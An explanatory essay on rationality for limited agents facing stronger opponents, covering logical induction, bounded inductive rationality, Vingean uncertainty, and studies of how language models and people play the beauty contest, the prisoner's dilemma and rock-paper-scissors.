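A good rule, such as taking undefended pawns, can become a weakness in chess because the opponent chooses which pawns to leave undefended. Investors who split their money equally don't have this problem, because nobody arranges share returns to ruin them.

Suppose the player always takes a pawn that looks free after a quick check. A pawn that really is free raises the expected score by 0.15, and a poisoned one lowers it by 0.40. If a fraction f of these pawns are poisoned, the rule is worth

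0.15 × (1 − f) − 0.40 × f = 0.15 − 0.55f

each time the player uses it. Club opponents mostly leave pawns undefended by accident. If one in ten is poisoned, the rule gains 0.095 on average, and it remains profitable until f reaches about 27%. An opponent who knows the rule can offer only poisoned pawns, so the player loses 0.40 each time.

Ignoring every free pawn isn't a good answer, because an opponent who expected that could leave pawns undefended at no risk. Every rule of this kind relies on some regularity in the environment and is only as reliable as that regularity. An opponent needs some skill to find out which regularities a player relies on and change them. Programmers have built chess engines that try to do this against people.

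Opponents also matter to bounded optimality, since they belong to the environment E. If two people race to multiply five-digit numbers and only one has a pocket calculator, both are boundedly optimal if each uses the best method available to them, but the one with the calculator wins every round. Similarly, a person could play chess as well as any human brain can and still lose every game to a stronger machine, so the losses would not show that the person was irrational.

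If the environment contains only that machine, bounded optimality can't distinguish good play from bad, because every program the person's brain can run scores zero. All of them tie for best, including one that resigns on the first move. Distinguishing them requires an environment with some opponents the person could beat, or a utility that rewards something besides winning, such as lasting longer.

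Limits can sometimes help. Two ideal rational agents who play a fixed number of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma will betray each other in every round. Each player does better by betraying in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman which shows that two players with limited memory can mostly cooperate in equilibrium. This works only if their memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds.

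### Whether limits excuse everything

A chess player who takes a poisoned pawn could always say that it was the best choice available to a brain as tired and hurried as theirs. If that excuse is valid, no choice seems to count as irrational under a bounded standard.

Expected utility theory once had a similar problem. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, recall that early economists struggled to say exactly what utility people were maximizing, so it was easy to call any choice rational after the event. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms gave them conditions they could state in advance. A bounded standard likewise requires us to specify the machine, the environment and the goal before we look at the behaviour. It can then be quite strict. A player fails this standard if he or she spends two of three remaining minutes on a forced move, or falls for the same trap every week,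 because the same brain could run a better program.

The harder problem is deciding how much of a person to count as part of the machine. If the machine includes only the speed and memory of a human brain, almost everyone falls well short of the best program it could run. But once it also includes all of someone's habits and moods, only one program can run on it, and that program is automatically the best. None of these theories includes a rule for where to draw the line. For practical purposes, it makes sense to treat as fixed only what the person couldn't have changed in the time they had to prepare.

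Critics can still object that a researcher may choose the goal to fit the behaviour. Pothos and Pleskac discuss a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people test a rule. By strict logic they should look for a counterexample, but most look for confirmation. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater later showed that these choices make sense if people are trying to reduce their uncertainty as much as possible. That could be a discovery about how people reason or a generous reading of a mistake. Researchers can find out by testing whether the same goal predicts what people do in new puzzles.

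An essay on the science website Edge goes further and claims that human thinking is finely tuned to make the most of the brain's limited resources. This claim needs evidence for each task, because a brain well tuned for recognizing faces may be badly tuned for choosing pensions.

Having only three minutes and a human brain may excuse the player for taking a poisoned pawn, but it doesn't make the move good. This distinction matters in medicine and law, where, as Pothos and Pleskac point out, people want decisions that are as good as possible, not merely adequate.

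### Safe from whom?

Another way to define rationality for limited agents is to ask who could exploit them. The money pump and the Dutch book set the strictest test, which an agent passes only if nobody could profit from its inconsistencies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) relaxes this test by considering only exploiters limited to a certain class of programs.

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner who gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as "White can force a win from this position", and revises the probabilities each day. The reasoner has to buy shares in each statement from traders, and sell shares to them, at a price equal to the statement's probability. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process, like a community of mathematicians, publishes proofs. On any day, a trader's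 holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that fits the proofs so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed figure but have no upper limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and never changes the price. A trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, each share brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit while the possible loss stays fixed.

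A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it in this way. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program combines more and more traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that combined trader would make almost no profit.

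Such prices exist even for a statement like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents", because Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to respond gradually to changes in price. Without this requirement, no price would be stable, since below 50 cents the statement is true and everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false and everyone should sell. With it, a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

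A reasoner who meets the criterion learns to use any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, for instance, the reasoner will eventually give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. A trader with enough computing power to calculate those digits could buy shares only for the digits that are 7s, paying about 10 cents for each share worth a dollar. By keeping a limited number of bets open at a time, this trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, and the reasoner would still satisfy the criterion.

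Rationality in this sense is a matter of degree. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, the exact definition of efficiency isn't crucial. Stricter limits on the traders produce a faster reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber". A person could be safe from being exploited by a friend with a spreadsheet but not by a superhuman AI.

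The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it rules out unlimited losses but still allows large ones while the reasoner is learning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can predict how long a reasoner will take to become nearly certain of each provable statement, and they call their program impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. We therefore can't use the theory to measure how far a person is from the best that a person could do.

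### Testing promises

Logical induction is about beliefs, but the chess player also has to choose a move. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for agents who face a series of decisions. For each decision, the agent makes a choice and estimates the reward it will bring. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended choice and a promised reward. One hypothesis might be "Take any pawn that looks free, and you will score 0.6 on average."

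The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by following its advice, and goes on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward that follows. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets them try again from time to time. If an opponent starts using every free pawn as a trap, the pawn-grabbing hypothesis runs out of money and the agent stops following it.

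Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can cope with an opponent that predicts it. Suppose the agent can take 50p for certain or choose a box. The box contains £1 if a copy of the agent's program, run on the same problem, takes the 50p, and is empty otherwise. An ideal rational agent that always knew its choice in advance would face a contradiction. If it knew it would take the 50p, the box would contain £1, so it should choose the box. If it knew it would choose the box, the box would be empty, so it should take the 50p. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent tries the box, finds it empty each time and learns to take the 50p.

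They also prove a more general result. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward in each round, its average reward will eventually be at least the average of those guaranteed amounts. This protects it in the long run from schemes that drain its money. The result is less useful in rock-paper-scissors, where every move can lose, so the only guaranteed reward is the one for losing. To do better, a player needs some way of being unpredictable.

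The theory doesn't specify how to make the best use of ten hours on a particular computer, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could do this for every problem. They note that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. Their own agents can be built for any suitable set of hypotheses but behave well only in the long run. Also, except in trivial cases, an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within some time limit can't run within that limit. This matters against a stronger opponent because it means nobody can fairly test every strategy as demanding as their own thinking, let alone those that only a superhuman AI could follow.

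### Knowing that you will lose, but not how

A person facing a stronger reasoner must also decide how far to trust their own judgment that it has made a mistake. Yudkowsky calls a reasoner *efficient* if you can't find such mistakes in advance. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives two definitions, each relative to a particular observer and domain. An AI is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its preferences at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

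An efficient AI can still make mistakes. An engine may misjudge a position by half a pawn, but a player who can't tell whether its evaluation is too high or too low has no better estimate to use. Stockfish is not epistemically efficient about fortresses relative to players who know that it overrates the side with extra pieces. Efficiency can disappear when the observer learns something new. Strong Go programs seemed instrumentally efficient relative to amateurs until amateurs learned the tactics that beat them.

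A weaker player can predict that an efficient opponent will win, but can't predict all its moves. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the better a program is, the surer we are of the result and the less sure of its next move. This only applies when the opponent can play better than the person predicting it. The child at noughts and crosses can predict a perfect opponent quite well, because the child already knows how to play perfectly.

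The theory of the ideal rational agent does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that for someone who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, knowing that a program will follow the best policy is the same as knowing what that policy is. But the two are very different for the player with three minutes left. If Deep Blue leaves a pawn undefended, the player can reasonably suspect a trap without being able to find it.

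### Trading against a better-informed market

A trader in a share market can be perfectly consistent and still lose steadily. Suppose the true value of a share is equally likely to be anything from £40 to £60. A trader who doesn't know the value offers to buy or sell at £50, which is the correct average. A better-informed trader sells to them only when the share is worth less than £50, and buys only when it is worth more. The shares the first trader buys are worth £45 on average, and those they sell are worth £55, so they lose an average of £5 per trade. Their beliefs obey the laws of probability and are right on average, so no Dutch book is possible. They lose because they let someone who knows more decide when to trade.

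Under the logical induction criterion, whether this is a failure of rationality depends on how the other trader knows the value. If an efficient program could have worked it out from information both traders had, a reasoner who met the criterion would eventually learn to do the same. If it took far more computing power, the reasoner could keep losing. But a person, unlike Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner, doesn't have to trade at their own prices. Keeping the money is an option with a known payoff, so Oesterheld and colleagues' agent would learn to do at least as well on average as someone who never traded. That result assumes an endless series of decisions with limited stakes, whereas a person who puts all their savings into the first tip may have no money left to trade again.

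Efficiency is of more immediate use. Suppose a share trades at £50 and the person estimates its value at £55. If the market is epistemically efficient relative to them, the difference is not a reason to buy, because it's more likely that they have missed something than that everyone else has. The market is not efficient relative to an employee who knows that the company's main product has just failed a safety test, since they can tell that the price is too high, though trading on that knowledge may well be illegal. Everyone else can use the information in market prices without trying to beat the market, by buying a cheap fund that holds all the shares at their market prices.

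The evidence on frequent trading supports this advice, though not quite for the reason in the example. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, 2000) examined the accounts of 66,465 households at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Most of the shortfall came from the cost of trading rather than poor choices of shares.

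The trader is also in a state of Vingean uncertainty. They can't say which of their trades will lose money, but they can predict that a long series of trades against better-informed people will. They can act on that prediction by not trading, whereas the rules of chess require the player to move even when every option is bad.

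## How well people and AI systems predict each other's choices

In most games the right choice depends on what the other side will do, so even the stronger player has to predict it. An AI system can't predict a person's choices through skill at calculation alone, because people don't choose by perfect calculation.

Game theorists often avoid the problem by assuming *common knowledge of rationality*. Each player is rational, each knows that the others are, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end. "Rational" here means that a player picks a best response to what they expect the others to do. This is a much stronger assumption than that all the players are rational. Two ideal rational agents who knew nothing about each other would lack this common knowledge, and each might sensibly prepare for an opponent who makes mistakes.

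### The beauty contest

A guessing game called the beauty contest shows how much the assumption matters. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a competition to pick the prettiest faces. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes a version in which contestants choose six faces out of 100, and whoever comes closest to the general consensus wins. To win, contestants should ignore their own taste and predict how the others will vote. Hervé Moulin's 1986 version uses numbers instead of faces. In its usual form, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

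The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than about 67, and a rational player has no reason to guess higher. A player who knows that the others are rational can expect no guesses above 67, which puts the target at 44 or less. A player who also knows that the others know this can expect no guesses above 44, which puts the target at 30 or less. Every further layer of knowledge lowers the limit by a third, to 20, 13, 9 and so on. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) count eleven steps before 0 is the only guess left, in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Under common knowledge of rationality, everyone therefore guesses 0. This is also an equilibrium, since no player can do better by changing only their own guess.

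Real people rarely get that far. *Level-k reasoning* is a simple model of where they stop. A level-0 player picks a number without thinking about the others, and such guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22. In general,

level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)^k.

According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), people typically stop at level 1 or 2, even in laboratories where they have plenty of time and something to write on.

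When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the two-thirds game in a 1995 study, the average guess was 36.73. In a large group with that average, the target is about 24.5.

| Guess | Reasoning behind it | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Level 0 | 25.5 |
| 33 | Level 1 | 8.5 |
| 22 | Level 2 | 2.5 |
| 15 | Level 3 | 9.5 |
| 0 | Common knowledge of rationality | 24.5 |

A player who guessed 0 would lose to anyone who guessed a number from 1 to 48. The elimination argument is valid, but its premise is false for this group. An ideal rational agent who knew how people usually play would guess about 24. Guessing 0 is therefore no more rational than guessing 22, and it loses because it rests on a wrong belief about the other players. Level 3 does worse than level 2 for the same reason.

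### Language models in the contest

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had language models play 16 versions of the contest that earlier researchers had run with people. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and collected 50 answers from each model for each version. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, gives the main figures. When the target was two-thirds of the average, as in Nagel's game, people averaged 36.73 and the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72 and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00.

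These guesses suggest that the models overestimate how much people reason, some much more than others. The winning number for a human group was 13.5, half of 27. Claude Sonnet 4's average guess was within a point of that, while the Llama model's was more than 11 points too low. But a low guess is also a good reply to other language models, so it is an error about people only if the model was predicting how people would play.

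Alekseenko and colleagues also compared Llama models of different sizes. The smallest guessed about as high as people or higher, while the largest came much closer to 0, the theoretical answer. More capable models can therefore guess too low to win against human opponents. The models also seemed to reflect some of the differences between people. When the prompt described the player as someone who scores badly on a test of careful thinking, they guessed higher, as people with low scores do.

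The contest is easier with only two players, because the lower number always wins. If one player guesses 30 and the other 60, the target is 30. A guess of 0 can therefore never lose, even if the player overestimates the opponent. The models guessed low in this version too, but none of their written explanations included this reason. People often miss it as well. Only 16 of the 72 students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment chose 0 in at least one of two such contests.

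Other studies disagree about how deeply older models reason. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* places its models at levels 0 to 1 in the beauty contest, below human subjects. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained to reason step by step can outperform people. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) used a different game, in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. People typically reason three steps down from 20, to 17, while the models typically stopped after one step, at 19. So language models don't always overestimate people.

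*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of 2026 models. It compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, with records of people playing on MobLab, a platform for economics games. The models saw the group's average in each earlier round and then guessed a number for the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won most often, each in 17% of sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. How good these results are depends on group size, since an average player in a group of ten would win about 10% of the time.

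Knowing more economics did not make the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, better at guessing what people would do. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, won more often, although it answered 78% of questions from an international economics olympiad correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95%.

### What people expect of a language model

People can misjudge AI systems in the same way. In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the two-thirds contest for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share of students who guessed 0 was 4.2% against people and 15.3% against the models.

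Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they did so because the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize, which is an odd expectation because the prize was fixed.

Some of the change may come from practice, because every student played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the human version of this contest was the first task, the difference between the averages shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. In the remaining sessions, the share of zeros rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase was only marginally significant.

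Both models had guessed 50, so the students who expected deep reasoning were badly wrong, but they still won. In a group of three, a player's own guess has a large effect on the average. Against two guesses of 50, a guess of 0 makes the target 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50, and any other guess below 50 also wins. If the models had guessed 20 and 30, a guess of 0 would have made the target 11 and lost to the 20, whereas a guess of 15 would have won.

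Beliefs about what AI does also go out of date quickly. The students overestimated the models of 2023, but the same belief would have been more accurate for the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested.

### When a habit meets a pattern

Players in the beauty contest usually have to guess what strangers will do, but in repeated games they can learn from an opponent's earlier moves. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested how well language models learn this way at rock-paper-scissors and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each played three matches of 50 rounds against each of two simple programs.

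Each program followed its own rule about 80% of the time after a win or a loss, and chose at random after a tie. One program repeated its move after a win and switched to the move that beats its last one after a loss. The models finished an average of 4.5 wins ahead of it, and people finished 2.0 ahead. The other program switched to the move that its last one beats after a win and repeated its move after a loss. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this program, but the models finished 6.4 behind. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, finished 20 behind.

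Much of this happened because the models, after a loss, usually switched to the move that their own last move would have beaten. A model that plays scissors and loses to rock, for example, tends to play paper next. Paper beats the program that repeats a winning move, which plays rock again, but loses to the program that switches after a win, which plays scissors. The model does the same thing against both programs, so its success against the first doesn't show that it had worked out its opponent. People adapted better. Against the program that repeats a losing move, they became much more likely to repeat their own winning move, which is the right reply.

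Each model played only three matches against each program, so the figures for single models are rough. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may not behave the same way.

People can also compete successfully against programs that learn. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a repeated game in which each player has two actions. Both roles earn the same at equilibrium, but one is harder to play. The player in the easy role should mostly choose the action with their biggest possible payoff, while the player in the hard role should mostly avoid theirs. People first played each other (in 32 pairs, judging by the reported statistics), and only 15% of those in the hard role outscored their opponents.

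In another experiment, people played against two learning programs. One predicted a person's next choice from how often they had made each choice before. The other also allowed for how the person would react to the program's moves. People scored about as well against the programs as other people had scored against each other, and the same role was still the harder one to play. The temptation built into the game lowered their scores more than playing a machine instead of a person did. But both programs were simple, and neither started with any knowledge of human habits.

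### Betraying a willing partner

Zheng and colleagues also had the six models play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. If both players cooperated, each got 65 points, and if both betrayed, each got 35. If only one betrayed, that player got 100 and the other got 10. The figures for people come from a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó.

| What the players knew | Cooperation by people | Cooperation by models |
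|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| 0% chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| 50% chance of another round each time | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| 75% chance of another round each time | 37.6% | 37.8% |

The first two rows describe the same game in different words. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Raising the chance from 50% to 75% made people more cooperative but had almost no effect on the models.

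Models varied widely around these averages. With a 75% chance of another round, Claude 3.5 cooperated 98.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 0.8%. Betrayal is the textbook answer for a single round, but always betraying can lower a player's score in a game that lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until betrayed, a player who always cooperates earns an average of 4 × 65 = 260 points. A player who always betrays earns 100 in the first round and 35 in each of the others, for an average of 205. But against a partner like Claude 3.5, which kept cooperating almost regardless of what the other player did, always betraying would earn close to 100 points a round. The better policy therefore depends on the partner, and a player who betrays everyone doesn't learn when cooperating would have earned more.

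### Retrieved answers and worked-out ones

Teo, an independent researcher, offers a theory of why models and people play differently. People have limited memory and attention, so their choices differ from the textbook solution by a systematic correction, which Teo calls δ (delta):

human choice = textbook choice + δ.

Teo argues that a language model trained on many textbooks can retrieve the solution to a well-known game without doing the work that produces δ in people, so its choice is the textbook one. A model that reasons at length is also limited, but by computing budget and text length, so its errors should follow a different pattern from people's. In a game that no training text covers, the model would have to work out an answer and would make errors of its own.

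Teo ran no experiment, and the existing evidence is mixed. One test Teo proposes is to describe the same game in several ways. People's choices should stay much the same, while those of a model that relies on retrieval should shift. The two versions of the one-round prisoner's dilemma fit this prediction well. But the textbook choice in that game is to betray, and in one earlier study Teo surveys, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The model wasn't retrieving the textbook solution, but it may have been retrieving the many texts that praise cooperation.

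### Whether the mistake protects people

Anyone who has seen Nagel's results can tell in advance that 22 would do better than 0 against ordinary people, so a system that guesses 0 against them is not instrumentally efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, relative to that person. For now, a person with some experience of other people can beat a system that is better at calculating in this game. The advantage doesn't extend to the two-player version, where 0 never loses, or to games like rock-paper-scissors, where a safe strategy requires no prediction.

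Huang and colleagues found that models matched human behaviour more closely when they described how a whole population would choose than when they made the choices themselves. Across several economics games, GPT-5.6 Sol's own choices, repeated many times, differed from people's by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, while its descriptions differed by only 6.5. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 27 and 9. These models can evidently predict fairly well how people play, but they don't use those predictions unless someone asks. In the beauty contest, using them would take one more step, multiplying the predicted average by two-thirds.

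To win a beauty contest, a system has to predict people's guesses and then choose the best response. Training on human data doesn't automatically teach it the second step. The models in *BehaviorBench* that other teams had already trained on human behaviour won between 2% and 14% of their beauty contests, no better than the general-purpose ones. A perfect imitation of Nagel's players would guess 37 on average, when the winning number was about 24. Programmers have tried to combine prediction and best response with chess engines trained on human games.

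Training an AI model to predict crowds is also easier than training it to predict individuals. Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 650,000 examples of human choices, survey answers and research findings. The training improved the models' predictions of how a population would respond by 46% to 63%, but improved their results on individual-level tasks by only 4% to 12%. Even the best of the 20 models missed a person's next choice in a game by an average of 18 points out of 100 after being shown that person's earlier rounds.

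Being individually hard to predict therefore protects a person more reliably than the machine's high estimate of human reasoning does, but a modest edge in prediction is enough to win a long contest. Suppose a program correctly guesses a person's next move in rock-paper-scissors 40% of the time, rather than the one time in three expected by chance, and always plays the move that beats its guess. If its wrong guesses split evenly between ties and losses, it wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, which puts it about 100 wins ahead after 1,000 rounds.

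## What a weaker player can guarantee in a zero-sum game

A program that predicts 40% of a person's moves at rock-paper-scissors relies on the person's habits. The person can prevent this by rolling a die before each round, out of the program's sight, and playing rock on a 1 or 2, paper on a 3 or 4, and scissors on a 5 or 6. The program will then guess right one time in three on average, however intelligent it is.

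Count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Whatever the program plays, the die produces the winning reply, the same move and the losing reply a third of the time each. The person's average payoff is therefore

(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) = 0.

The program may have access to the person's rule and a record of every game the person has played. Neither helps, because the next roll doesn't depend on either.

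Someone who plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, is less safe.

| Opponent always plays | Person's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Rock | (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) = 0 |
| Paper | (0.4 × −1) + (0.3 × 1) = −0.10 |
| Scissors | (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.10 |

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) defines a player's exploitability as what a fully rational opponent can earn above the value of the game. This person's exploitability is 0.10 a round, the loss to an opponent who always plays paper, and the die roller's is zero.

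### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value. Let p be the probabilities with which the first player chooses among their strategies, q the second player's probabilities, and u(p, q) the first player's average payoff. Then there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)] = v.

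On the left side of the equation, the first player announces p, and the second player picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the second player announces q first. By the theorem, both orders give the same expected payoff. The order can matter when players can't randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces a definite move loses the round, while one who announces only that they will play each move with probability 1/3 still breaks even on average.

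A minimax strategy is a p that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v against every q. The theorem places no condition on how the opponent chooses q, so the guarantee holds against a superhuman AI as well as a child.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. Over 300 rounds, a die roller's final margin has a standard deviation of about 14 wins, so they could easily finish ten wins behind or ahead through luck.

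### Programs that beat people at rock-paper-scissors

People who try to be random in their heads do worse than they would by rolling a die. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 52 students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds against a program. They earned money for wins and ties, and breaking even would have paid 50 yuan.

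The program contained five or ten simple predictors. One predicted the student's next move from what that student had usually played after the same last move. Another did the same with the last two moves, another with the last three, and so on. Before each round the program checked which predictor would have scored best over the last five or ten rounds, and followed that one.

It beat more than 95% of the students, by an average of 36 or 37 wins depending on the version. One student won 47 rounds, tied 55 and lost 198. A student who chose every move by rolling a die would have had about an even chance of finishing ahead.

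The students played rock only slightly more often than the other moves, on average about 107 times, compared with 96 for paper and 97 for scissors. An opponent who always played paper would have finished only about ten wins ahead. The rest of the program's margin came from patterns in the order of the students' moves, which a player would have missed by checking only that their three totals were roughly equal.

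No single predictor was best against everyone, which suggests that people have different habits. The same weakness shows up in matching pennies, a simpler game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a program that beat most of its human opponents. These programs did little more than count or update a few probabilities. A far more capable system might find more patterns in a person's moves, but it could not find any if the person picked each move by rolling a die.

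### Learning against an unknown opponent

Rolling a die also gives up any expected profit. Against someone who plays rock every time, a player who rolls a die still only breaks even on average, while one who always plays paper would win every round. *Testing randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) observes that it is easy to avoid losing this kind of game but hard to take every opportunity to win.

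Regret puts a number on the missed opportunity, by comparing the player's result with that of the best single action in hindsight. A method called multiplicative weights keeps regret low against any opponent, without needing to know who the opponent is:

1. Give each of the N available actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
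3. After the round, work out the loss that each action would have brought, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply the action's weight by e^(−η × loss).

The number η (eta) sets how fast the player learns. If the match lasts T rounds and η is √(8 ln N / T), then

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) × ln N).

In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as a loss of 0, a tie as 0.5 and a defeat as 1. For a match of 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.03. If the opponent opens with rock, paper keeps its weight of 1 because it would have won, while rock falls to 0.985 and scissors to 0.971. In the next round, the player chooses paper with a probability of 33.8%, rock with 33.3% and scissors with 32.8%. One round barely changes the weights, but a lasting habit in the opponent's play gradually shifts them a long way.

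With N = 3 and T = 10,000, the bound is √(5,000 × 1.0986), or about 74, which is 0.0074 a round. A win and a defeat differ by 1 on this scale and by 2 on the earlier one, so the player's average payoff is at most 0.015 below that of the best single move.

In any round the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero, so at least one of them would break even or better if played for the whole match. The learner's average payoff is therefore at least −0.015 against any opponent, including one that knows the method and remembers every round. This is slightly below the die's expected payoff of 0. Against the person who plays rock 40% of the time, always playing paper earns an average of 0.10 per round, so the learner earns at least 0.085, while the die still averages 0.

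The learner's guarantee is weaker in short matches. Over 300 rounds, the bound is about 13 rounds' worth, or 0.086 per round in payoff, which could offset nearly all of the learner's gain against the same opponent.

Regret also compares the player only with the actions on the list. Suppose the opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order. Playing the same move every round breaks even against this opponent, so a player with no regret may win nothing, even though the pattern is easy to beat. Adding strategies to the list fixes this problem. There are 27 rules for choosing a move from the opponent's last move, and one of them beats this opponent every time. Using all 27 as the actions raises the regret bound over 10,000 rounds from 74 to 128, and a list of a million strategies raises it only to 263.

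The last figure shows where greater computing power helps. A machine can update a million weights between rounds, while a person would struggle to update 27. But the longer list of strategies helps the machine only if the opponent's play has a pattern that one of them can exploit.

A person who thinks they have spotted a habit may want to exploit it right away, but doing so makes them less safe. If a die roller switches to paper in one extra round in ten, they earn 0.01 a round from the person who prefers rock, but would lose 0.10 a round to someone who always played scissors. A clever opponent might play rock too often at first to lure them into playing paper.

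One answer is to suppose that the opponent has the habit with probability p and is otherwise a perfect player who knows what you are trying to do, and then to find the equilibrium of that larger game. Game theorists call this a restricted Nash response, and Milec and colleagues build on it. They also describe a method by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm for repeated games, in which a player tracks how much the opponent's mistakes have given away and risks no more than that. In rock-paper-scissors the player would have nothing to risk, because no move loses on average to someone who chooses by rolling a die, so an opponent's odd habits give nothing away. In poker the player can have something to risk, because a bad call can lose money even to an opponent who is only playing safe.

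### What extra memory buys

A die gives a player new randomness in every round. A weaker player may instead have to choose a plan before the match and carry it out with only a small memory. In *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, Neyman asks how much smarter an opponent would have to be to predict such a player's moves.

Game theorists often measure how smart a player is by the size of a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. A machine that copies its opponent's last move at matching pennies needs two states, one that plays heads and one that plays tails. After each round, it goes to the state that plays the move its opponent just made.

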